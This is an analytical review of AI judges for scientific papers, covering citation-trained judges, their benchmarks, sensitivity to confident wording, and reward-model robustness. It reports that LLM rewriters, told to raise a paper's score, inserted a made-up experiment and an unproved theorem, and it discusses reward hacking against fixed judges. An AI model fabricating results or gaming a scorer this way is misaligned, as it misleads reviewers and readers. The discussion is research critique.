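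GPT-5.4 beat Scientific Judge by 87.5% to 83.5% in computer science, the field closest to the conference papers in the earlier tests. Two other general models, MiniMax-M3 (86.7%) and GLM-5.1 (84.3%), also beat Scientific Judge there but trailed it overall. The field samples are small, so GPT-5.4's lead in computer science and Scientific Judge's leads in maths and physics could all be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that a 30-billion-parameter open model matched GPT-5.4 on this task after training, which is useful to anyone who needs millions of comparisons at low cost.

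Some of the gain from training may come from more consistent answers instead of better judgement. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. The first score is so far below guessing that the model must usually have changed its answer when the order of the pair changed, or given no usable answer. Qwen3-30B started much higher, but if all its failures came from inconsistent answers, it would have scored about 85% with only one order per pair. Tong and colleagues don't report accuracy for single orders, so the size of this effect is unknown.

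On the main test, a judge can also choose correctly by recalling how a paper turned out instead of predicting it. The test papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the training data of the general models, including the Qwen models behind Scientific Judge, probably contained a good deal about the famous ones. In one example, the judge picks a paper on a software library for 3D data, and its explanation includes the claim that the library had over 10,000 citations by 2025. In another, the explanation says that a method for analysing particle collisions has become a standard tool.

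### Newer papers and unfamiliar fields

Papers from 2025 give a better test of foresight. On 904 pairs from that year, training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%. The underlying model was released in July 2025 and could have read some of these papers, so Tong and colleagues also looked separately at 194 pairs from September to December, which it could not have read. Accuracy on those pairs rose about as much, from 69.6% to 81.4%, which is good evidence that training did more than help the model recall papers it had already read.

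However, the citation counts for this test date from July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. In computer science and physics, the two papers in each pair already differed by at least 32 citations. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early popularity, which may not last.

To test how well the models judge fields they weren't trained on, the researchers trained new versions on only the computer-science pairs. Qwen3-30B still improved on maths, physics and the other fields, but less than it had when trained on every field. On the same test pairs from the three unfamiliar fields combined, GPT-5.4 got 79.7% right and the computer-science version of Qwen3-30B got 74.3%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

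Qwen2.5-32B did as well after training on computer science alone as after training on every field, and it matched GPT-5.4. Training on every field used almost ten times as many pairs of papers, most of them in physics, but made no visible difference even to the model's accuracy in physics. What the model learned therefore can't have depended much on the subject. It may have learned to recognize general signs that a paper will be widely used, or just to give the same answer whichever paper came first.

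Biology papers were harder to judge. On 160 pairs from bioRxiv, a preprint site for biology, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6% after training on all the arXiv fields. With so few pairs, the gain could be due to chance, and 70.6% is low for pairs whose citation counts typically differed by 134.

### Why 88.5% on ICLR papers is less than it seems

Tong and colleagues also tested whether a judge trained on citations can predict reviewers' ratings. On 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5%. Bao's team estimates that two human reviewers agree on 61.0% of pairs, which may suggest that the judge predicts reviewers' ratings better than reviewers predict each other's.

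The two figures come from very different pairs. For each year from 2017 to 2026, the researchers discarded the half of the papers with the least confident reviewers and the half with the most divided ratings. They then kept only the top and bottom tenths by average rating and paired high papers with low ones. The median gap was 6.1 points on what they call a 1-to-10 scale. One pair consists of a theoretical paper on neural networks, rated 10, and a paper on building a list of emotive words in Amharic, rated 0. A rating of 0 doesn't fit the stated scale, so the researchers may have rescaled some ratings, but the two papers clearly come from opposite ends of the conference's ratings.

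Reviewers would also agree on such pairs much more often. The 61.0% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers. Suppose three such reviewers had rated each paper, and an outside reviewer compared one paper from the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth. Under the earlier noise model, the outside reviewer would agree with their ranking about 90% of the time. Discarding papers with divided ratings would probably raise this figure. So 88.5% is roughly what one human reviewer would achieve, although the judge also had to pick the right paper in both presentation orders. Even before training, the model got more than three-quarters of the pairs right under that rule.

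A similar test used Altmetric scores, which measure online attention from sources such as news, social media and policy documents. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3% on 599 pairs. The researchers again chose pairs with large gaps in score, and online attention is an even weaker measure of scientific quality than citations are.

The tests on 2025 papers, ICLR ratings, Altmetric scores and biology included no frontier models. They show that training improved the Qwen models, but not whether Scientific Judge is better than GPT-5.4 at these tasks. The two performed about equally well on the one test that included both.

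### Controls for author, institution and topic

Scientific Judge is not given the authors' names, but a title can reveal where a paper came from. In one of the 2025 pairs, the judge correctly picked Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting structured information from text. Its stated reasons included the report's "brand power".

Tong and colleagues tested whether such cues explain the gains by building 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science academic and appeared in the same quarter and subcategory. They matched the papers in another 245 pairs by topic, using embeddings of the titles and abstracts. Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, so the models learned more than how to recognise a well-known group or a popular subject area.

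Reputation may still affect the results despite these controls. Two papers by one academic can have different co-authors, and one may come from a collaboration with a famous company. The topic matching is also loose, so one paper in a pair may use a more fashionable method. The tests did not include any frontier models.

### Using the judge to train an idea generator

Scientific Judge was also meant to serve as a reward model. Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version to train Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and proposes a follow-up. For each paper, Scientific Thinker writes eight ideas, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins five of seven earns 0.71. Training uses the same advantage formula as before.

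The researchers then asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which ideas had more potential and took a majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker beat its untrained version on 81.5% of the 200 test papers. Much of that improvement didn't depend on citation data, since the Thinker still won 73.0% of the time when it was trained with an untrained Qwen model as the reward. On papers from later in 2025, it won 83.0% of the time with the citation-trained judge and 70.5% with the untrained one, so citation training seems to have made the judge a better reward model by this measure.

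The measure has two weaknesses. The three voting models received the same prompt used to train the judge, which asked which of two papers would have more citations. A high win rate therefore shows that Scientific Thinker learned to write what language models expect to be cited. The ideas are also written as finished abstracts, several of which report successful experiments that nobody has run. For example, one abstract states that a proposed system for financial reasoning reduces errors and achieves high accuracy. A judge that accepts such claims will favour the idea with the more impressive invented results. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that without experiments, the ratings may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

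The vote among the three prompted models scored 84.4% on Scientific Judge's benchmark, compared with 82.7% for Scientific Judge. The description suggests that each voter saw the papers in only one order, which is easier, so the higher score doesn't prove that the prompted models are better. Still, the highest published score on the benchmark comes from models that weren't trained for the task.

Other researchers have begun using Scientific Judge to measure quality. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports how often the 30-billion-parameter judge prefers a machine-written research proposal to a reconstruction of one funded by the US National Science Foundation. The judge has to predict citations for all the papers each project would produce. It learned from abstracts of finished papers, so its accuracy on proposals is unknown.

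### Do citations measure quality?

The argument for citations is that they combine the judgements of many researchers over years, whereas a conference decision depends on a few people at one moment. Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over an unlimited future:

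$$I(p) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)],$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. This sum may be infinite, so they compare two papers by the long-run difference between their totals.

The training labels are much cruder than this definition. They come from citation counts at a single date, when the newest papers in the training data had been public for only about a year. A paper that the field ignores at first and later relies on would be labeled the weaker paper in some of its pairs. Tong and colleagues list this delay in recognition among their limitations.

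A topic's popularity also affects citation counts. In one of the 2025 pairs, the judge correctly preferred a report on training language models to a paper with machine-checked proofs about a system of logic. It described the logic paper as rigorous and valuable but less likely to attract broad attention. That is a sensible reason to predict fewer citations, but it isn't evidence about which work was better. In another pair, the judge wrongly chose a paper with a new benchmark and method. The other paper, an overview of the latest version of a popular image-recognition system, had received more citations.

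Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to Scientific Judge's use of citations as a training signal. They argue that citations accumulate over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and play no part in editors' and reviewers' decisions. They instead trained models on where papers were published, sorting journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. In management research, their best model placed 59.2% of short research pitches in the right tier, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members and an average of 31.1% for eleven frontier models.

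Using a journal's tier avoids the delay, but reputation still plays a role because authors' standing can also influence editors. The margin over the frontier models is also hard to interpret. A model that ranked every pitch correctly but placed each one a tier too high would get only 25% of the tiers right, the same as guessing. Gong and colleagues report that the frontier models favoured the higher tiers, so poor calibration may explain part of the gap.

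Even if citation counts perfectly measured what a community values, they would not show how its members differ. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals. The researchers sometimes had opposite preferences on the same pair, for instance because one valued new concepts and another valued broad use. A judge trained on total citations would give both researchers the same answer, so it could not match both preferences.

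Citations may also become a worse signal as language models help to write papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models from different companies chose which papers to cite from the same panels of papers on a single topic. The models shared a preference that could be predicted from titles and abstracts, and experts given the same panels did not show it. If authors accept models' citation suggestions often enough, citation counts will partly reflect this preference, and a judge trained on those counts will learn it.

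### Review scores and later citations

Review scores and citations correlate moderately when the sample includes both accepted and rejected papers. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reports a rank correlation of 0.46 between scores and citation rates for ICLR papers, but attributes most of it to the publicity that accepted papers get. When accepted and rejected papers were analyzed separately, the correlations were small.

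Studies of accepted papers alone have found the same weak relationship between reviewer scores and citations. Hoepner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.148 across 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, and Cortes and Lawrence found practically none among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which inevitably weakens the correlation somewhat. But the scores would still be little help to a conference trying to identify which of its accepted papers will be highly cited.

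Authors may predict the citations of their own papers better than reviewers do. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares reviewers' scores with authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023. Over the following 16 months, papers that authors ranked high collected clearly more citations than those they ranked low, while the difference between papers that reviewers scored high and low was not statistically significant. The two most cited papers had initial scores of only 5 to 6, but their authors had ranked both first.

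Highly cited papers also tend to divide reviewers, according to *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021). Tong and colleagues' ICLR test left out the papers with the most divided ratings, so it probably excluded many papers whose review scores and citation counts don't match. That helps explain why a judge trained on citations could predict review scores so well even though the two measures are only weakly related.

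*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses chains of citations to estimate how far ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 changed the direction of later work. Reviewers' scores had essentially no relation to this measure either. The study doesn't conclude that peer review has failed, since reviewers may be selecting for rigour and fit with the conference instead.

The choice of citation data can change how LLM judges compare with human reviewers. An earlier version of *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) used citation counts from March 2026. Human scores had a correlation of only 0.189 with those counts and one of the prompted methods had 0.201, so the two seemed to perform equally well. Counts collected from another source in August gave much stronger correlations, and the study no longer claims parity. In the newer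 data, the ten papers that human reviewers rated highest, out of 126, included 5 of the 13 most cited, compared with about one expected by chance. Some researchers have begun to collect several counts per paper, as Akella and colleagues did with citations after three, five and ten years.

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second judge trained on citations, and reports a much larger advantage over human reviewers than the one reported for Scientific Judge over GPT-5.4. The team first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human reviews, then rewarded it for ratings that matched a fifth of a paper's later citation count, capped at a rating of 10. On 1,000 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published, ReviewGuard's ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human scores.

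The published averages don't support the human figure. The most cited tenth of these papers had an average human rating of 5.32 and the least cited tenth had 5.06, with no steady trend in between. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, those averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.05. The description of the training data is also inconsistent. The 20,861 papers reportedly used for fine-tuning are the whole dataset, yet they reportedly include none of the 1,000 test papers. If the model had seen the test papers, its score of 0.776 would overstate how well it can predict citations for new papers.

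## Whether judges respond to the science or to the wording

A judge that agrees with reviewers may be assessing the research, or it may be responding to features that usually accompany good research, such as fluent prose and confident claims. These explanations can't be separated using ordinary papers, because careful researchers tend to write careful papers. Suppose the polish of the writing correlates at 0.7 with the opinion that reviewers share. If two reviewers correlate at 0.4, the noise model used earlier implies that each correlates with the shared opinion at 0.63. A judge that looked only at polish would then correlate with a single reviewer at 0.7 × 0.63, or 0.44, which is slightly higher than the correlation between two reviewers.

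That agreement would end once authors started writing for the judge. If they all ran their papers through the same rewriting program, the papers would be about equally polished and the judge's scores would be almost useless to an editor. To find out what a judge responds to, researchers have to change a paper's wording without changing the science and see whether the score changes.

### Confident and hedged versions of the same papers

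Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran this test on the same 504 ICLR 2026 papers they had used to measure agreement with reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 write four new versions of each paper. Two versions were both grammatical but differed in features that linguists associate with native and non-native academic English, such as the range of vocabulary. The other two were a confident version with more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", and a hedged version with more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests".

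Claude was instructed to keep each claim's scope, evidence and meaning. It rewrote one section at a time without seeing the rest of the paper, which made it harder to add content. Between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged. Scores on an automatic measure of factual consistency, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.895 for the hedged versions to 0.982 for the non-native ones. The hedged versions were bound to score lowest, since "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy".

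Six models then reviewed every version separately, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Original | Confident | Hedged | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% |
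| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% |

All six models preferred the confident version. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version, so the confident wording raised its acceptance rate by 18 percentage points. Random variation between reviews would have produced about as many changes in each direction, as happened with the native and non-native versions (7.5% and 8.5%).

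The scores for the original papers support the claim that the models penalise heavy hedging, but not Macharla Vasu and colleagues' broader conclusion that the models systematically reward confident rhetoric. The hedged version scored below the original with every model, but the confident version scored significantly above it only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma, by about a tenth of a point. With Claude and Gemini, the confident version scored below the original. The hedged version also differed much more from the original, averaging 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original and 0.8 in the confident version. An author who already writes plainly would therefore gain little by sounding more certain.

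Further edits to the same papers support the same conclusion. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from GPT, Claude and Gemini, while removing boosters clearly changed only Claude's scores. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered all three models' scores still further. The researchers made these edits with word lists and simple rules, so some of the drop may come from awkward sentences.

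Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored every kind of rewrite at least half a point lower than the original on average, while its scores for confident and hedged papers differed by 0.22 points. Some unintended change in the rewrites therefore affected Gemini's scores more than the difference between confident and hedged wording did.

All six models rated the confident version of a paper higher than the hedged version for soundness, significance and evidence, even though both versions presented the same evidence. Only three rated it higher for clarity, the criterion that wording should affect. Lower scores for hedged papers are partly defensible, since cautious wording can show that authors doubt their results.

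All six models gave the native and non-native versions nearly the same overall ratings, though four rated the native version slightly higher for clarity. The versions differed enough for a preference to show, because GPT-5.5 favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one when the prompt told it to give weight to style. The result is encouraging for authors who write in a second language, but the non-native versions were only a model's imitation of such writing and lacked the grammatical errors that real manuscripts may contain.

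*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) includes results for newer models, but it also shows how easily such tests can mislead. Among papers that first scored 1 to 3, GPT-5.5's average score rose by 0.42 to 0.83 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.25 to 0.67 after the rhetoric about novelty, evidence or scope was rewritten, whether the rewrite was positive or negative. A likely reason is that some of these papers had scored low by chance in their first review, so a second review would have raised the average even without a rewrite.

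### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

In their ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues tested whether an LLM could raise a paper's review score by rewriting it to please an LLM reviewer. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers, then gave each paper and its review to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 with instructions to rewrite the paper for a higher score. They used four versions of the instructions, which made 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer. The rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a 10-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

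Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and describe the changes as cosmetic. But the 0.45 points don't measure the effect of wording alone, because the rewriter was given the review and instructed, in all four prompts, to address every weakness. Some changes may have improved the explanations. The researchers inspected five papers that had gained at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes, but one paper now included a made-up experiment with accuracy figures, and another included a new theorem without a proof.

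Rewarding invented experiments is a more serious weakness in a judge than favoring confident prose. A human reviewer who read only the manuscript might also fail to notice that experiments were invented, though the missing proof should be easier to spot.

The rewriters also added 78% more hedging words than they removed. This is unlikely to explain the gain, since heavy hedging lowered scores in the other experiment. The gain more plausibly came from the added emphasis, the apparent answers to criticisms and the invented content. Text hidden in a paper can also raise some models' scores.

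### Reviews that resemble one another

Baumann and colleagues also found that the models' reviews were more alike than human reviews, as measured by embedding similarity. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when written by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.811 when written by humans. Across different papers, the average was 0.646 for GPT's reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.470 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

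The experiment exaggerates the effect because it used a single prompt. The gap was much smaller among reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026. Those that Pangram's detector classed as fully machine-written had an average similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. No phrase of six or more words appeared in even 1% of the machine-written reviews that the researchers sampled. Different prompts and models evidently restore much of the variety.

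Similar reviews matter because a conference relies on averaging to cancel out reviewers' errors. If each judge's scores correlate at $a$ with those of a new human reviewer, and at $c$ with each other, then the mean of $k$ judges correlates with the new reviewer at

$$a\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

Two human reviewers' scores at ICLR 2026 correlated at 0.18, so the mean score of three reviewers would correlate at 0.27 with a fourth reviewer's. In the 60-paper sample, the models' scores correlated at 0.15 with human reviewers' scores but at 0.49 with each other. The mean score of three such models would therefore correlate at only 0.18 with a human reviewer's. Adding more reviewers could not raise the correlation above 0.42 for people or 0.21 for these models. The sample is small and both models have newer successors, but the formula shows why a panel of models can add little to a single one.

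On 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and machine-written reviews, the average human score predicted the conference's acceptance decisions with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average machine-written score. But there were more human reviews, so their average was less noisy. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUROCs were 0.798 and 0.751. Some of the remaining gap could arise because area chairs gave less weight to reviews they suspected a model had written.

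### The case against machine-written reviews

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They say automated reviewing must at least preserve the variety of reviewers' opinions and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. They take their results as evidence that current models do neither.

Their main argument is that relying on one model would repeat the same errors across a conference. People have different biases, so a panel's errors partly cancel, and a trick that sways one reviewer may not work on the next. With a single model, a successful rewriting strategy works on every paper it reviews. They also argue that the prospect of better models doesn't justify deploying systems that fail now. They would still let models do work that people can check quickly, such as finding invented references, and they want conferences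 to test any system against rewritten papers before using it.

Human reviewers also seem to respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who call their evidence preliminary, in which the same scientific content received lower ratings when it was written in non-native-like English. They also cite a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, where submissions from non-English-speaking countries had lower acceptance rates even after adjustment for other factors. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested the rewritten papers on human reviewers, so neither shows that models are easier to sway than people. Models may even treat native and non-native English more fairly than people do.

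This reply also weakens the argument that errors cancel. Averaging removes only the biases that differ between reviewers. If most reviewers prefer fluent English, a larger panel will prefer it just as much. The argument therefore depends on how much human bias is shared, which these experiments did not measure. The argument is stronger when applied to gaming, because an author can repeatedly test drafts on a public model before submitting, but can't do that with an unknown panel of reviewers.

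Supporters can also point to AAAI-26, whose AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers. This kind of review gives authors less to gain from rewriting their papers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered the survey said the AI reviews had changed their evaluation, while more than half said the reviews had not. Baumann and colleagues also see the AAAI results as consistent with their position, because respondents regarded the AI reviews as an addition to human ones. The two sides disagree in practice mainly about whether a model's verdict should count towards acceptance.

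Some of the evidence in favour of machine-written reviews comes from grades given by other models, as when GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's reviews in every comparison. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) is a reason to treat such grades with caution. It tests 29 measures that use a language model to grade peer reviews, on six rewrites of each of 674 human reviews. The rewrites changed only the wording or organisation and kept the reviewers' points. Systematic changes in the grades were widespread, and they were negligible for few of the measures.

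### Reward models and reworded answers

Trained judges can be just as sensitive to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The changes ranged from natural ones, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to artificial ones, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the question in a simple cipher. They tested seven leading scalar reward models and three generative ones, and all lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. The scalar model that scored highest on the original items was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes.

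Formatting explains part of the high scores on RewardBench's maths items. In the original data, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had learned to rely on the format, a concern the RewardBench paper had raised.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If $s$ is the human score, $r$ the model's score for the answer and $\tilde r$ its score for the paraphrase, the training loss is

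$$\mathcal{L} = (r-s)^2 + \alpha(r-\tilde r)^2.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10. Suppose people gave an answer 4 points, while the model gave it 4.5 and a paraphrase of it 3.5. The first term would be 0.25 and the second 10, so training would mostly push the model's two scores together. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | Consistency-trained, original items | Consistency-trained, altered items |
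|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new model lost less accuracy when the items changed, but it was less accurate on the originals, probably because it could rely less on accidental clues. In Safety, it was worse on both.

Most of the drops in the table come from changes that few authors would make to a paper. But paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5.0 points in Chat, 6.6 in Chat Hard and 11.8 in Safety. These drops exceed the two-to-three-point leads that trained judges of ideas and papers had over the best prompted models. The comparison is only suggestive, because rewording would probably lower the prompted models' accuracy too.

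No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a judge trained on papers, and the existing evidence is indirect. Claims of large improvements raised the scores given by the judges that Hoepner and colleagues trained on abstracts, and PaperScorer did better with page images than with plain text. The tests of Scientific Judge controlled for author and topic but not for wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues plan to release all their rewritten papers, which would let developers test trained judges on the same confident and hedged versions.

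### Writing for a fixed judge

A judge's errors matter more when someone optimises against it by searching for text that it scores highly. The search finds both good text and text that the judge overrates. Suppose the drafts of a paper vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. One draft in 1,000 contains an invented result, and the judge adds 6 points to its score, but it scores all the others accurately.

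If an author writes 8 drafts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, its true quality will on average be 1.4 points above that of a typical draft. With 100 drafts, the gain in true quality is about 2.3 points. With 4,000, there is a 98% chance that at least one draft contains the invented result, and such a draft will almost certainly score highest. The gain in true quality then falls to about 1.0 point, while the judge's score is nearly 7 points above average, even though the judge is as accurate on a typical draft as before.

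Reinforcement learning can produce the same result without thousands of drafts for each paper, because training can spread a trick from one answer in 1,000 to most answers. Scientific Judge can't check the invented experiments in Scientific Thinker's abstracts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the risk also arises when developers choose among a model's outputs or revise its prompts without changing its weights. An author who asks a model to rewrite a paper several times and submits the version with the best score is also choosing among outputs.

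*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues that measured how far a language model exploits a reward model's errors. They optimised a language model's answers against one reward model and scored the same answers with a second, which stood in for the true objective. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the second score. The gap between the two scores shows the extent of the exploitation.

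Developers can reduce the problem by making the judge harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several methods, including combining several reward models and randomly leaving out some of the scoring criteria at each training step. Consistency training also seems to help. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt, then had the standard and consistency-trained reward models each select one. Another language model preferred the consistency-trained model's selection in up to 59% of cases, depending on the set-up. Because the judge was also a language model, this result could reflect a preference that the two models share, although it remained when Wu and colleagues compared only answers of nearly equal length.

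## Why trained judges lead where they do

How far trained judges lead depends heavily on the measure. DeepReviewer's ratings had much smaller errors than o1's, but it was only slightly better at picking the better of two papers. Bao and colleagues' judge lost most of its lead over o4-mini when o4-mini compared ideas directly.

Four explanations are plausible. They could all be partly right, but each makes a prediction that researchers can test.

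| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Scale: the prompted judge uses the rating scale badly | The lead shrinks when researchers rescale its scores or get finer answers from it |
| Target: it looks for something other than what the labels record | It ranks papers better once it knows reviewers' criteria or has learned from their verdicts |
| Information: it knows less than reviewers do | It ranks papers better with the full text and related literature |
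| Test design: the comparison favours the trained judge | The lead shrinks with fair treatment of ties, current rivals and papers from other sources |

### Rescaling can't reorder papers

Suppose reviewers give six papers average ratings from 3 to 8, and two prompted judges score the same papers between 6.5 and 9. Doubling each of the judges' scores and subtracting 10 converts them to the reviewers' range.

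| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | | |
| Judge 1 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Judge 1, rescaled | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Judge 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 0.31 |
| Judge 2, rescaled | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1.67 | 0.31 |

Before rescaling, the two judges have the same average error. Afterwards, Judge 1 is perfect, while Judge 2's average error is still above the 1.5 that a judge would get by giving every paper 5.5. Judge 2's rank correlation stays at 0.31 and its pairwise accuracy at 60%, because an increasing function always keeps the paper with the higher score ahead. Macharla Vasu and colleagues fitted such a function to turn ratings into acceptance probabilities.

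Bad scaling explains most of the trained judges' lead in rating errors. GPT-4o's error in the comparison with OpenReviewer was almost entirely a constant offset, and Qin and colleagues removed most of DeepSeek-V3.2's offset by changing the prompt. But an offset can't explain a lead in rank correlation, such as the one Hoepner and colleagues measured. Ties might explain part of that lead, since no rescaling can separate two papers that both got a 7.

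### Getting finer answers from the same model

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model's probabilities for scores of 5, 6 and 7 are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 for one paper and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 for another. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the averages are 6.35 and 5.75.

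The average beat the single answer in 92 of 120 comparisons on RewardBench and MT-Bench, another collection of chatbot answers. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, using the average raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's single scores were equal in 17% of pairs, and the average was higher for the right answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half right, so breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points.

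Asking GPT-4o for a score out of 99 instead of 9 didn't help, because its single answers then tied in 20% of pairs. Asking for an explanation before the score cut the gain from averaging to 2.3 points, because the model had usually settled on one score by the end of the explanation, which left less to average.

GPT-4o did best on the four main sections of RewardBench, scoring 90.5%, when it compared two answers directly, without an explanation, and Wang and colleagues averaged its probabilities over both orders. It scored 88.4% when it wrote an explanation and gave a single verdict. The change brought it almost level with ArmoRM, the best trained judge in the 2024 results, which averaged 90.8% on the same sections. These are older models judging chatbot answers, so averaging might not help as much with papers, although ratings of papers bunch together in the same way.

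Comparing papers in pairs is another way to avoid ties. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 7,158 ICLR 2024 papers with GPT-4o mini. In the rating system, three copies of the model reviewed each paper and another combined the reviews into one rating, which was usually 6 or 7. In the ranking system, the model compared random pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a single order. Papers selected by ranking averaged 20.00 citations, compared with 11.41 for those selected by rating, 19.36 for the conference's own choices and 8.56 for a random selection.

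The ranking system judged each paper many more times. Its results levelled off only beyond 100,000 comparisons, or about 28 per paper, and with 1,000 it did about as well as random selection. Its success with citations also didn't carry over to reviewers' decisions. It accepted 41% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 31% for a random selection of the same size. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly on par with the overlap between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. But those committees accepted only about 23% of papers, so their overlap of nearly half was much further above chance.

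Comparing papers in pairs doesn't consistently predict reviewers' ratings better than scoring each paper separately. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 634 ICLR 2025 papers and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare papers from their titles and abstracts. The table gives rank correlations with the reviewers' average ratings.

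| Judge | Separate ratings, full paper | Pairs, full paper | Pairs, title and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.26 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| DeepReviewer-14B (trained) | 0.40 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | | | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | | | 0.41 |

Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.07. Comparing papers in pairs may have helped Gemini, made no difference to GLM and may have hurt gpt-oss-120b. None of the three came close to the trained judges with either method, so poor use of the rating scale can't fully explain why these models trail. The models gave their separate ratings using the AI Scientist's instructions. A different prompted system, AgentReview, reached a correlation of only 0.05 with gpt-oss-120b.

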